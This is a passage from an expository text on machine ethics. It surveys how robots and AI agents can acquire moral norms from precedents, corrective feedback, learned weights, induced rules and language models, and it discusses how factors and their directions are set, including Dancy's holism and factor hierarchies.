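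Horty now co-leads a larger project on the same problem, called AXAIS for short. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) is supporting it with €594,956 from December 2024 to November 2028, according to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*. The principal investigator is Agata Ciabattoni, a logician at TU Wien, and the other co-leader is Cristinel Mateis of the Austrian Institute of Technology. The project description describes the problems with hand-coding and machine learning the same way Canavotto and Horty do.

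AXAIS has two ways of acquiring norms. One is to translate large written codes, such as the road traffic regulations WWTF mentions in its German summary, into symbolic form automatically with help from large language models. The other is to derive complex normative information from simple decisions, as courts do. This generalizes the childminder idea. The two could complement each other, since written codes exist for traffic but not for the norms of a particular family.

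The published work closest to the second aim comes from Ciabattoni's group in Vienna, though the grant may or may not have funded it. Case bases collected from real life are often inconsistent from the start, a difficulty that step 5 of the procedure avoids. In *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, Morello and Ciabattoni (2025) address this difficulty by estimating how reliable each precedent is and using the estimates to predict outcomes even where precedents conflict. They present this as a step towards using such models in the design of AI agents.

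The follow-up paper, *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025), introduces a method called the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, which treats every applicable precedent as uncertain evidence for its outcome and learns from data how much weight to give each one. In a scheme of this kind, a single precedent that is right nine times out of ten outweighs three opposing ones that are each right six times out of ten, because odds of 9 to 1 exceed combined odds of about 3.4 to 1. The method gives each decision a confidence score, so a user can choose to accept only the more confident decisions. Morello and colleagues tested it on a legal dataset called DIAS, along with other extensions of the result model and a strong machine-learning baseline. The precedent-based methods performed about as well as the baseline, and slightly better in several settings, and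 are fully interpretable.

This is encouraging for the broader project because it suggests that explicit precedents need not reduce accuracy. But it is indirect evidence for the childminder. The experiment used the result model, so its precedents had no stated reasons, and the decisions were in the dataset before the program ran. Canavotto and Horty's robot would ask for each decision as the need arose and rely on the reason given with it. No experiment has yet shown how well ordinary people can supply such reasons.

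## Learning weights, defaults or rules from verdicts

The robot childminder stores each decision with its reason and asks a person whenever its precedents don't settle a question. Other systems also learn from a teacher's verdicts on particular cases, but they turn them into something more general, such as default rules, numerical weights, an explicit principle or the parameters of a language model. This lets them act in many situations that no verdict covers, though they choose what to do in quite different ways.

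### Default rules corrected by a judge

The design closest to Canavotto and Horty's is in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It adds a *reason theory* to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reason theory, taken from Horty's earlier work on default logic, consists of default rules, each linking a fact to an action that the fact favours, and a priority order among the rules. A rule applies unless a conflicting rule with higher priority defeats it.

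The paper's example is a small grid world in which the agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into somebody on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. People also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent starts with no rules and learns from a *moral judge*, who responds only when it has done something wrong. To see how one correction works, suppose the agent has already learned to rescue drowning people and to wait while somebody is on the bridge.

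1. The agent detects a person in the water and another on the bridge, who blocks the way.
2. No next step satisfies both rules, and the agent has no priority between them, so it picks one at random. Say it picks the rule about waiting.
3. It removes any action that would break this rule, which here means stepping towards the bridge, and stands still.
4. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person in the water, because that person was drowning.
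5. The agent checks whether it has a rule leading from drowning to rescue, and adds one if it does not. It then ranks this rule above every rule it has just acted on.

When the same two facts next conflict, the agent will go to the rescue.

The judge gives an outcome and a reason, as the parents do in the childminder example, but the agent keeps only the rules and their order, not the case. The new priority applies whenever the two rules conflict, even if other factors are present, whereas a precedent stops binding as soon as a new opposing factor appears. The agent also has no equivalent of the childminder's consistency check, so a judge who later took the opposite view could add the reverse priority. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. When the childminder would ask, this agent chooses at random and waits for a complaint. That is harmless in a simulation, but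 on a real bridge someone would already have been harmed by the time the complaint came.

Dargasz (2025) built the agent and tested it in simulated bridge worlds in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her judge was a program with two rules and a fixed priority that put rescuing people above not pushing them. Separate neural networks learned how to deliver the package, how to reach a drowning person and which steps would push somebody off the bridge. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the priority. In 1,000 test episodes on a seven-by-seven grid, it always delivered the package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which matches the number of episodes in which its two obligations conflicted.

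Dargasz compared it with an agent that learned from a single reward combining delivery and the moral aims, weighted so that the moral aims came first. In its own 1,000 episodes, that agent made all 874 possible rescues and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the person would fall in, and waited there.

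The reason-based agent could not do this, because its rules mention facts and not the likely consequences of acting on them. Dargasz showed this by starting every episode in the dilemma and making the drowning random. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent saved 761 people in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456 others into the water. With a 30% chance, it saved only 413 and still pushed 450. She sees some merit in this rigidity, since a reward-trained agent may suddenly change its behaviour at a threshold that nobody chose. She also accepts that there may be a point where the odds should change the priority, and her agent cannot find it.

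The separate reason theory did help when the world changed. Dargasz moved the spot where people fall in, and both agents did badly at first. The reason-based agent made 99 rescues in 396 episodes, and the reward-trained agent made 61 in 791. She repaired the reason-based agent by training a new rescue network, without changing its reasons. The reward-trained agent needed newly calculated reward weights and complete retraining. On a nine-by-nine map with three bridges, calculating the weights took longer than the two-hour limit, while the reason-based agent made 568 rescues in 577 episodes.

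These experiments show that the procedure can pass a small, known theory from one program to another, but not whether people would give useful corrections. They also show that teacher and learner can agree on a reason and still disagree about what it requires, a difficulty that would affect the childminder too. The judge took "do not push" to mean staying off an occupied bridge, whereas the network had learned only to avoid the collision.

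### Weights that fit the verdicts

A priority order ranks reasons, but it has no natural way of adding several weak reasons together against a strong one. Alcaraz and colleagues therefore give every reason a number. In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise favours eating the cake, with a weight of 2, and her hunger favours giving it to her, with a weight of 3. Other facts can change these weights. If your mother releases you from the promise, its weight drops to zero. The niece stole a toy this morning, which counts against rewarding her, but her regret makes the theft count for less. The program adds up the final weights for and against each option and permits whichever option comes out best.

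The teacher describes each training case by listing the considerations present and what each one bears on, and says which options are permissible. The teacher does not supply weights. A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, looks for them. It begins with ten lists of weights and scores each list by the number of verdicts it reproduces. It then combines parts of different lists, changes some numbers at random and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds. The program stores the best list it finds and no longer needs the cases.

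Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on invented cases. They generated random structures of considerations with hidden weights, derived the right answers for 500 cases, and used 200 for training and 300 for testing. The program identified the permissible options in about 90% of the test cases with 50 considerations, and in well over 80% with 100. Average accuracy stayed above 90% even when they replaced as many as 40% of the training verdicts with random ones. Precedents don't tolerate errors in this way, because one careless decision binds until somebody overrules it.

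The researchers wondered whether much of this robustness came from how the cases were described, so they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight of 2.5. The program was still right 62 to 73% of the time, depending on how it combined the weights. Learning raised this to between 90 and 95%, a gain of 22 to 28 percentage points. So the teacher had already supplied a large part of the answer by specifying which facts matter, which option each one bears on, and which facts modify others. Hidden weights had produced the verdicts, so the experiment could not show whether human verdicts follow any set of weights.

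There is a philosophical argument for letting weights vary with context. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticise a design in which an agent ranks its values once and for all. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but most philosophers accept that a promise can outweigh a child's welfare in other circumstances. Facts that strengthen or weaken a reason can represent such reversals, whereas a fixed priority between two default rules can do so only if more specific rules are added. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that reasons come in different kinds and should be more than numbers that one can always add up. Their criticism is directed at reinforcement learning, but it also raises a difficulty for the simple sum that Knoks and his co-authors used two years earlier.

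### Rules induced from a few cases

Given background knowledge and a set of cases with verdicts, inductive logic programming looks for an explicit general rule that yields the positive verdicts and none of the negative ones. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were early users of the method in machine ethics. With their colleague Armen, they built MedEthEx, a program for one type of dilemma involving three duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. The duties can combine in 18 ways, and the three researchers found that four training cases were enough to produce a principle covering all the others.

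Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the idea to any domain in which ethicists can reach a consensus. The ethicists name the ethically relevant features and say which of two actions is right in each training case. GenEth describes each action by how far it promotes or violates each feature, usually on a scale from −2 to 2. For instance, an action might score 1 for preventing harm to a patient and −1 for overriding the patient's wishes. The program stores roughly the most general principle that the training cases support, and applies it to new pairs of actions. In the Andersons' "Ethical Turing Test", ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, then used the approach in a simulated robot and a real one, whereas the robot childminder has not been taken that far.

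GenEth is more fragile than learning weights in one respect. Alcaraz and colleagues note that somebody has to remove contradictions from the training cases before GenEth can learn from them.

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a smaller study, shows the learning step in more detail. It imagines Hal, a robot in a care home, and Robin, its ethical teacher. Carla, a resident, asks Hal to fetch her some insulin from Dave, another resident. Hal asks Robin, who wants to know whether Dave is diabetic, because taking his insulin could then harm him. The program receives six observations of this kind, three of which Robin has marked as unethical, and derives the rule that taking insulin from someone is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. The rule is cautious by design, so the robot treats the action as unethical when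 it doesn't know whether the person is diabetic.

A second set of six observations, from the Covid-19 pandemic, yields the rule that it is unethical to help a resident go out if that resident has tested positive. When Sara later asks for help getting down to the gym, Hal recalls her positive test, refuses and explains why, though no one had given a verdict about the gym. The authors report no accuracy test and name the scarcity of ethical training examples as one of their main challenges.

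The insulin rule also leaves out how badly Carla needs the insulin, because urgency never varied in the few training cases. If she were in danger and Dave had plenty to spare, the rule would still forbid taking any of his. In the reason model, her emergency would be a new factor in favour of helping her, so Robin's earlier verdict would no longer determine the outcome.

### Language models trained or guided by verdicts

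All these methods need somebody to list the relevant facts first. A language model can instead take a situation described in ordinary sentences. Delphi, the network for ethical judgement described earlier, learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements of such situations. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that Delphi predicts moral judgements with high accuracy but has systematic biases. These biases are hard to trace because Delphi stores only network parameters. Its developers also combined it with symbolic moral reasoning, which made it more consistent and harder to mislead.

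High accuracy may also mean less than it seems to. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) notes that most machine ethics benchmarks require a single label for a very short story, so a model can succeed by picking up surface cues. It favours auditing a model's arguments as well as its verdicts. This is hard because moral arguments can't be checked automatically the way mathematics or code can. When language models rewarded their own moral arguments, they became decisive but easily swayed.

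Developers today usually shape a model's conduct by having people rate its behaviour and training the model on the ratings. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that moral behaviour learned this way does not carry over to new environments, and that the agent can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and give it relevant cases when it has to decide. The designers collect past cases and their verdicts in a repository. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the most similar cases and adds them to the model's instructions. This technique, sometimes called case law grounding, resembles legal practice, and people can inspect or amend the repository. But the retrieved cases guide the model without binding it. The model may follow a case that would be distinguished under the reason model, or depart from one that would be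 decisive under it, and the retrieval step doesn't check for either.

Jahn and colleagues keep the norms outside the language model. Their architecture, GRACE, extends the reason theory of Baum and colleagues to other kinds of agent. In their example, a therapy assistant begins with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The system then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

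The patient then sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. Nobody has ranked foreseeable harm against a patient's wishes, so GRACE treats both reporting and keeping quiet as permissible and lets the language model choose. The model can at least estimate how serious the danger is, so this is better than choosing at random. But it leaves the hardest question in the example to the component whose reasoning is least open to inspection. The assistant is hypothetical. Prototypes exist for reinforcement learning agents and language models, but Jahn and colleagues have yet to test how well GRACE takes advice from real people.

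### The same evenings decided three ways

The family's decisions in the robot childminder example allow a direct comparison of precedents, weights and rules. The mother let the girl out when a friend was waiting, her homework was done and it was raining. The father kept her in when a friend was waiting, it was raining and it was late. The grandmother let her out when a friend was waiting, a parent had promised and it was late.

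Now suppose that on a new evening a parent has promised, it is raining and it is late, and no friend has come.

| What the robot stores | What it learns from the three decisions | New evening |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Friend above rain, lateness above friend, promise above lateness | Open: ask |
| Weights | 2.5 for every factor | Stay in, by 5 to 2.5 |
| An induced rule | Stay in if it is late and nobody has promised; otherwise go out | Go out |

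The precedents do not settle the matter. The grandmother ranked the promise above lateness, but it was not raining that evening. The father ranked lateness above the friend, but nobody had made a promise.

The published search method of Alcaraz and colleagues starts with every weight at 2.5. These weights already reproduce all three verdicts, so the search would stop without changing them. Two factors then outweigh one, and the girl stays in. Other weights fit the verdicts just as well. If the promise weighs 5, lateness 3, the friend 2, and rain and homework 1 each, she goes out by 5 to 4. If the promise weighs only 3.5, she stays in. These last two sets of weights fit both the adults' verdicts and their stated reasons, so even asking for reasons would not have settled the answer.

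The induced rule is equally underdetermined. No single condition separates the evening at home from the other two, but each of four pairs does: late and nobody has promised, late and raining, raining and homework unfinished, and homework unfinished and nobody has promised. Each pair gives a rule under which the girl stays in if both conditions hold. The table uses the pair that best matches what the father and the grandmother said. On the new evening, she goes out under two of the four rules and stays in under the other two.

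The family gains a robot that seldom has to telephone. The precedents settle 22 of the 64 possible situations. Equal weights settle 44 and produce a tie in the rest, while the rule settles all 64. The rule agrees with the precedents in all 22 situations they decide. The weights do slightly worse because they come from the verdicts alone. For example, they produce a tie between the friend and the rain, although the mother had said which mattered more.

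The rule can go wrong in situations that the three decisions did not cover. If it is raining, the girl has a cough and nothing counts in favour of going out, she still goes out under the rule because it is not late. None of the three decisions involved a cough. The robot could explain itself clearly by citing its rule, but none of the parents had adopted that rule. They also could not tell from the robot's behaviour which of its answers came from them and which came from the choice of learning method. More verdicts would eliminate some of the competing weights and rules, but a new combination of factors can always reveal a disagreement among those that remain.

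How much this matters depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether anyone is available to ask. A guess may be better than calling parents on a plane when the question is about the garden, but probably not when it is about Carla's insulin. A designer could also have the robot keep all the simplest rules that fit and act without asking only when they give the same answer. On the new evening the rules split two against two, so the robot would call the parents.

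## Which factors count, and in which direction

Both uses of the reason model need a list of factors and a direction for each one. Before the robot childminder stored any precedents, its designers specified that a waiting friend favours going out and that rain favours staying in. A classifier's training data already provides the list, since every column is a feature, but a column headed "colour" has no direction until somebody assigns one. Without directions, a precedent would apply only to identical situations, because we couldn't tell which differences strengthen the case for the same decision.

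### Experts coding cases by hand

For HYPO and CATO, people who knew trade secrets law supplied both the factors and their directions. CATO has 26 factors, thirteen for each side, which legal experts drew from the facts of decided cases. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists them all with the side each one favours. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement, and it helps the defendant if the plaintiff revealed the information during negotiations. Some distinctions between factors are subtle. One factor applies if a competitor *could* have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and another applies only if the defendant actually did so.

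The absence of a factor is usually neutral. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, explains that where an absence does help the other side, CATO has a second factor for it. CATO has only one such pair, *security measures*, which favours the plaintiff, and *no security measures*, which favours the defendant. A case can have neither factor if the plaintiff took some precautions but too few to count in her favour.

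Drawing up a list of factors is slow because scholars have to go through hundreds of cases, as Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) note in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*. The work also depends on the coder's judgement. When Bench-Capon assigns factors to some real trade secrets cases, he warns that the analysis is his own and that nobody should rely on it in court.

Outside trade secrets law, a direction can be more controversial. In the reoffending example by van Woerkom and colleagues, sex is one of the dimensions, and men count as higher risk. Given that order, a woman whom the system rates as high risk becomes a precedent for rating a man with the same age and record as high risk. Many people would object to this even if the statistics strongly supported it. They would have to object to the inputs, because no decided case introduced the order.

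### Directions computed from the labels

Directions can also come from the training data. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma use the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Let x be a feature and let y be the label, with 1 for outcome s and 0 for the other outcome. Over all the examples,

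r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, higher values of the feature favour s, and if it is negative, lower values do. Factors work the same way, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

Categories such as mushroom colours have no natural order, so Prakken and Ratsma rank them by each one's correlation with the label. The colour with the highest correlation with "edible" favours that outcome most.

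The method is quick and needs no expert, but it can rank categories misleadingly. If each category is treated as a yes-or-no feature, its correlation with the outcome depends on how common the category is as well as on how often it goes with the outcome. Suppose 500 of 1,000 mushrooms are edible: 350 of the 500 brown ones, 130 of the 480 white ones and all 20 green ones. The correlations with "edible" are 0.40 for brown, 0.14 for green and −0.44 for white. Brown therefore ranks above green, even though three in ten brown mushrooms are inedible and all the green ones are edible. An edible green mushroom would then be a precedent for eating a brown one that is otherwise the same. Ranking the colours by the share that is edible would avoid this mistake, though with only 20 green mushrooms, their share might be due to chance.

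A more general problem is that a correlation measures only one feature at a time. Prakken and Ratsma imagine mushroom data in which large size and purple colour both correlate with being edible, although purple indicates edibility only in large mushrooms. They add that the number of conflicts in a case base depends partly on how the directions of its features were set.

### Language models as coders

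Neither method helps much when cases are written as ordinary text. A language model can identify which factors from an existing list are present in a case, or it can propose the list itself.

Gray and colleagues tried both on 174 American court opinions about whether police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. They gave two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, the reasoning sections of 50 opinions, ten at a time, and asked for candidate factors. A person who did not know this area of law then merged and reworded the candidates. In a parallel run, language models did the merging too. To compare the lists, the researchers recorded which factors appeared in each opinion and trained simple statistical models to predict the court's decision from them. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect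 prediction.

| Who drew up the list | Who found the factors in the opinions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Experts | Language model | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Language model, then a person | Language model | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Language models only | Language model | 0.36 at best |

The test set contained only about 35 opinions, so small gaps between these scores mean little. But the fully automatic lists clearly did worst. Some of their factors were too vague, such as "unusual behavior", and others were legally irrelevant. For instance, all the new lists included the officer's training and experience. Courts mention it constantly, but it affects whether a judge believes the officer, not whether the driver was suspicious. The person who merged the candidates also missed this. However, one model proposed a factor that the experts' list lacked, disguise, based on a case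 about boxes in Christmas wrapping paper.

Later work suggests that language models are better used to find the factors than to decide the case. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) reports that language models could discover new factors but struggled to reason from precedents without a formal framework. When asked to do everything in one step, a model sometimes just counted the factors on each side, even when instructed to ignore which side each factor favoured.

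The most recent accuracy figure is high, but it comes from easy texts. Zhang and Ashley had one language model write thousands of passages of two to four sentences, most of them built around a single CATO factor, and had other models label them. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217 (98.6%). The researchers could also detect all 26 factors almost perfectly from the internal activity of three small language models processing the passages. However, a simple program using only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the models may have been responding to typical phrases. In one model, the same internal feature was the best single indicator both that a product could be reverse-engineered and that somebody had done it. Zhang and Ashley have not yet tested the method on real opinions, which are much harder because they are long, mix several factors and contain disputed facts.

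In these experiments, the legal catalogue or the court's conclusion determined which side a factor favoured. Neither Gray and colleagues nor Zhang and Ashley asked whether a factor favours the same side in every case.

### Dancy's holism about reasons

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature which favours something in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. The opposing view, *atomism*, is that a reason keeps its direction wherever it occurs. Dancy's argument for holism has four steps.

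1. Reasons for belief can change direction. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The same appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue.
2. Ordinary reasons for action can change direction too. The fact that there will be nobody much around is sometimes a good reason to go somewhere and sometimes a good reason to stay away.
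3. Moral reasons are reasons like any others, and it would be strange if they alone followed a different logic.
4. So moral reasons can change direction as well.

Dancy goes further and argues, more controversially, that morality does not depend on general principles. The fourth claim alone is a problem for the reason model, because the model sorts all factors into two fixed groups before it is given a case.

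An atomist can reply that the example gives only part of the reason. On this view, the whole reason is that the thing looks red *to someone who has not taken the drug*, and this always favours believing that it is red. Dancy answers that this confuses reasons with the conditions that allow them to count. If you promised to do something, the promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is an *enabler*, a condition that allows the promise to count, rather than a second reason. He accepts that some reasons may never change direction, but he thinks this would be due to what those reasons are about, not to the nature of reasons in general.

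For a designer, whether the listed features are complete in the atomist's sense matters more than who is right about the word "reason". Features that people can easily name and sensors can easily detect, such as a red appearance or an empty park, are usually incomplete.

### A consistent teacher who looks inconsistent

In an invented example, a robot is learning when to press the switch of a living-room lamp. Its teacher wants the lamp on after dark and off by day. The two factors are that the lamp is *on* and that it is *dark* outside.

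| | By day | After dark |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | Leave the switch | Press |
| Lamp on | Press | Leave the switch |

The teacher is consistent, and her policy can be stated in one sentence. But the lamp being on favours pressing the switch by day and leaving it alone after dark, so this factor has no fixed direction.

No choice of directions makes these four decisions consistent under the result model. If the lamp being on and darkness both favour pressing, the decision to press by day with the lamp on requires the robot to press in the dark with the lamp on, but the teacher leaves the switch alone in that case. Otherwise, at least one factor favours leaving the switch. The teacher leaves it by day when the lamp is off. If the lamp being on favours leaving it, she should also leave it by day when the lamp is on, but she presses. If darkness favours leaving it, she should also leave it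 in the dark when the lamp is off, but she presses then too.

The procedure from the childminder example would not catch the mistake. If the designers decide that both factors favour pressing, the teacher might say one afternoon, "Press it, because the lamp is on." That evening the robot finds the lamp on and nothing on its list against pressing, so it presses, and the room goes dark. It doesn't ask first, because a precedent forces the outcome.

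Correlations do not help either. Suppose four-fifths of the recorded decisions were made in the daytime, and the lamp is on in half of the daytime records and half of the after-dark records. The correlation between the lamp being on and pressing is then 0.6, but it would be −0.6 if four-fifths of the decisions were made after dark. The computed direction therefore depends on when people kept records. Darkness has zero correlation with pressing in both cases, so it gets no direction, although the right decision always depends on it.

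The purple mushrooms are a milder problem than a reason that reverses direction, which makes the model give wrong answers. Purple is a good sign in large mushrooms and irrelevant in small ones, but it is never a bad sign, so the correct labels do not conflict. The result model just leaves too many cases undecided. For example, an edible small purple mushroom will not count as a precedent for an otherwise identical small white one, even though colour makes no difference at that size. The same happens whenever a reason becomes irrelevant in some cases but never reverses, provided the relevant features are on the list and no stated reason omits one.

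Prakken and Ratsma concede that their model cannot express dependencies between factors or dimensions, and that it may therefore be less suitable for explaining non-linear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature can depend on others. The theorem by Liu and colleagues described earlier allows some such dependence. A classifier's outputs are consistent as long as each feature always pushes the outcome in the same direction, even if its effect is sometimes zero. But a neural network or a decision tree can easily learn the lamp table, which no fixed set of directions fits.

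### Redefining factors or dropping directions

Some reversals come only from an awkward description of the situation, and the simplest repair is to describe it differently. In the lamp example, the designers could ask whether the lamp should be on or off, instead of whether to press the switch. Darkness then always favours "on", and the lamp's present state no longer matters.

Where no better description is available, designers can combine features into a new factor, as the atomist recommends. For example, "on by day" favours pressing the switch and "on after dark" favours leaving it alone. CATO similarly has one factor for disclosing the secret to outsiders, which helps the defendant, and another for disclosures under confidentiality restrictions, which helps the plaintiff. But CATO's second factor need not replace the first, as it would for the atomist. Bench-Capon's coding of the dispute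 between Boeing and Sierracin includes both, so the disclosure still counts for the defendant and the restrictions count for the plaintiff.

Combined factors can represent any policy, but if every combination of features becomes its own factor, each precedent settles only the situation it came from. There are also many combinations to consider, since 26 factors already form 325 pairs. Designers therefore have to combine only the features that interact, and they may not know which ones do until the robot has turned off the lamp. They then have to recode the old precedents as well. This repair fixes only the reversals that somebody has noticed, so it doesn't address the holist's worry about the next one.

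A more radical option is to do without directions. Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues, whose work inspired the method of Prakken and Ratsma, treat each case as a set of features with an outcome and start from a default outcome. A case is an exception to another if it has all the other's features plus more, and the opposite outcome. This approach can handle the lamp example. By default the robot leaves the switch. A lit lamp is an exception, and so is darkness. The two together are an exception to both of these, so the robot again leaves the switch.

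This fully accommodates the holist, since any added feature can change the outcome either way, but it loses the a fortiori constraint. Suppose a plaintiff won even though she had disclosed the information and it was obtainable elsewhere. In a new dispute, everything is the same except that the information is not obtainable elsewhere. The plaintiff's claim is now even stronger, but the approach of Čyras and colleagues cannot use the first case to support it, because that case has a feature the new one lacks.

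In the definition that van Woerkom and colleagues use, a dimension is only partially ordered, so some of its values may have no ranking between them. A designer who suspects that a feature can change direction could leave its values unranked. A precedent would then apply only to situations with the same value on that feature, while the other features kept their directions. For the lamp, this would mean asking the teacher about all four situations, which is tedious but safe. Leaving values unranked seems a sensible precaution for any feature whose direction people would hesitate to state.

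### Factors in layers

The remaining reply is to keep each factor's direction fixed but drop the assumption that every factor bears directly on the outcome. In a *factor hierarchy*, low-level factors support or oppose intermediate ones, which bear on the questions that decide the case.

CATO already had such a hierarchy, with legal *issues* at the top, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes how a court can weigh factors one issue at a time. For example, disclosure in negotiations counts against finding that the parties had a confidential relationship, and the defendant's awareness that the information was confidential counts in favor. The court decides which set of factors is stronger, in line with precedent, then moves to the next issue.

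Bench-Capon shows how much this can change by applying it to F1, the trade secrets dispute that neither precedent could settle. The bribery of an employee establishes that the defendant used improper means, since no factor opposes it. On secrecy, the plaintiff's security measures have to outweigh her disclosure to outsiders, as they did in c1. On whether the information was valuable, the measures have to outweigh the possibility of reverse engineering. For this issue, Bench-Capon cites a real case in which the court protected the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, a drink, although others could easily have copied it. The plaintiff therefore wins F1. A court comparing whole cases could have distinguished the lemonade case because it involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, but that difference is irrelevant when each issue is compared separately.

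Canavotto and Horty also treat decisions about intermediate factors as binding. They introduced the model in *Reasoning with Hierarchies of Open-Textured Predicates* and defend it with a family example in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023). Two parents, Jo and Jack, decide whether their children may have ice cream. The decision depends on whether the child behaved at home and whether the child misbehaved at school. Behaving at home depends on having a tidy room, which in turn depends on factors such as folding clothes, making the bed and not throwing toys on the floor.

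Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she threw her toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo decides in steps whether Emma may have ice cream. Jo concludes that Emma tidied her room, because she folded her clothes, and so behaved at home. Jo also concludes that Emma misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive. Jo still allows the ice cream, because good behaviour at home matters more. Each step adds its own ranking to the priority order.

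Max then asks Jack for ice cream. Max has made his bed and interrupted his teacher, so he shares no low-level factor with Emma. In the ordinary reason model, Jo's decision ranks folded clothes above scattered toys and inattention, which has no bearing on Max. In the hierarchical model, Max has also behaved at home and misbehaved at school. Jo has already ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school, so Jack must give Max the ice cream.

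### Do intermediate factors do any work?

Bench-Capon objected to this in a 2023 note, which Canavotto and Horty quote and answer. He accepts that decisions about issues should bind later courts, because issues appear in legislation and leading cases, and judges have to resolve them. He argues that intermediate factors lack this standing because the people who built the systems invented them to describe how judges reason, and there is no sign that judges use them or would recognise them. CATO needed them only to work out which low-level factors could substitute for each other or cancel each other out. He concludes that an outcome forced only through intermediate factors is not really forced.

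Canavotto and Horty do not dispute Bench-Capon's account of trade secrets law, but they are interested in normative reasoning more widely. Families largely agree that making the bed is part of tidying a room and that a tidy room is part of behaving well at home. If Jo and Jack did not agree on this, Jo's ranking would have little force over Jack, but the same is true of low-level factors that people do not share. They also think Bench-Capon has the explanation backwards, and that folding clothes and making the bed can stand in for each other *because* both contribute to a tidy room.

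The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bench-Capon objects that a court should not be bound by concepts it never used. This is persuasive when somebody has imposed a hierarchy on old judgments, but much less so when the teacher herself says, as Jo does, "he behaved at home, and that matters more". A robot that asks for reasons could record such statements if its users thought in those terms.

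The model can also represent something close to Dancy's enablers. In another version of the story, Emma folded her clothes and handed in her homework but was inattentive, and there are no toys on the floor. Jo decides that the homework means Emma behaved at school. Emma may have ice cream because she behaved at home. Later, Max folded his clothes and was inattentive, but he did not hand in homework. Under the ordinary reason model, Jack must say yes, because Emma's case established that folded clothes outweigh inattention. Under the hierarchical model, Jack may refuse, because Max, unlike Emma, misbehaved at school.

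Bench-Capon would avoid the bad result by adding the homework to Jo's reason. Canavotto and Horty reply that parents expect homework and do not give treats for it. The homework is an enabler. It stops the inattention from counting against Emma but is not a reason for ice cream. They cite Dancy for the term and suggest that the hierarchy could be used to identify enablers, but leave a precise definition to future work.

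A hierarchy can also deal with full reversals. In the lamp example, we can add two intermediate factors, *electricity is being wasted* and *the room is too dark*, and have the robot press the switch if either is present. The lamp being on always counts in favour of the first and against the second, and darkness outside does the opposite. When the lamp is on and it is dark outside, electricity is not being wasted, because of the darkness, and the room is not too dark, because of the lamp, so the robot leaves the switch alone. This hierarchy fits all four of the teacher's decisions. Whether a lit lamp favours pressing the switch still depends on whether it is dark outside, but each link in the hierarchy always has the same direction.

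This answers the holist better than combined factors do, because it explains why the direction changes, and the explanation also applies to situations nobody has discussed. If the robot learns that a sleeping child needs the room dark, it only has to revise what counts as too dark. But the holist can make the same argument about the higher-level factors. Wasted electricity is normally a reason to press the switch, but if the family is on holiday and wants burglars to think somebody is at home, the light should stay on. The designers can call this light useful rather than wasted, and perhaps they can always find a description like that. Dancy would say that they are then using their own judgement about each new case to decide where the factors go, and the hierarchy only records the results. That seems right about where the knowledge comes from, but it matters less in practice, since a household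 may need only a few layers before the exceptions become rare enough for the robot to ask about them.

### What a hierarchy demands

Hierarchies complicate reasoning from precedents, and language models have had difficulty with the added complexity. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) gave six models 253 test problems for each of three tasks, using the CATO hierarchy and pairs of cases with four factors each. In the first task, which was to list the differences that might distinguish the precedent, all six models got every answer right.

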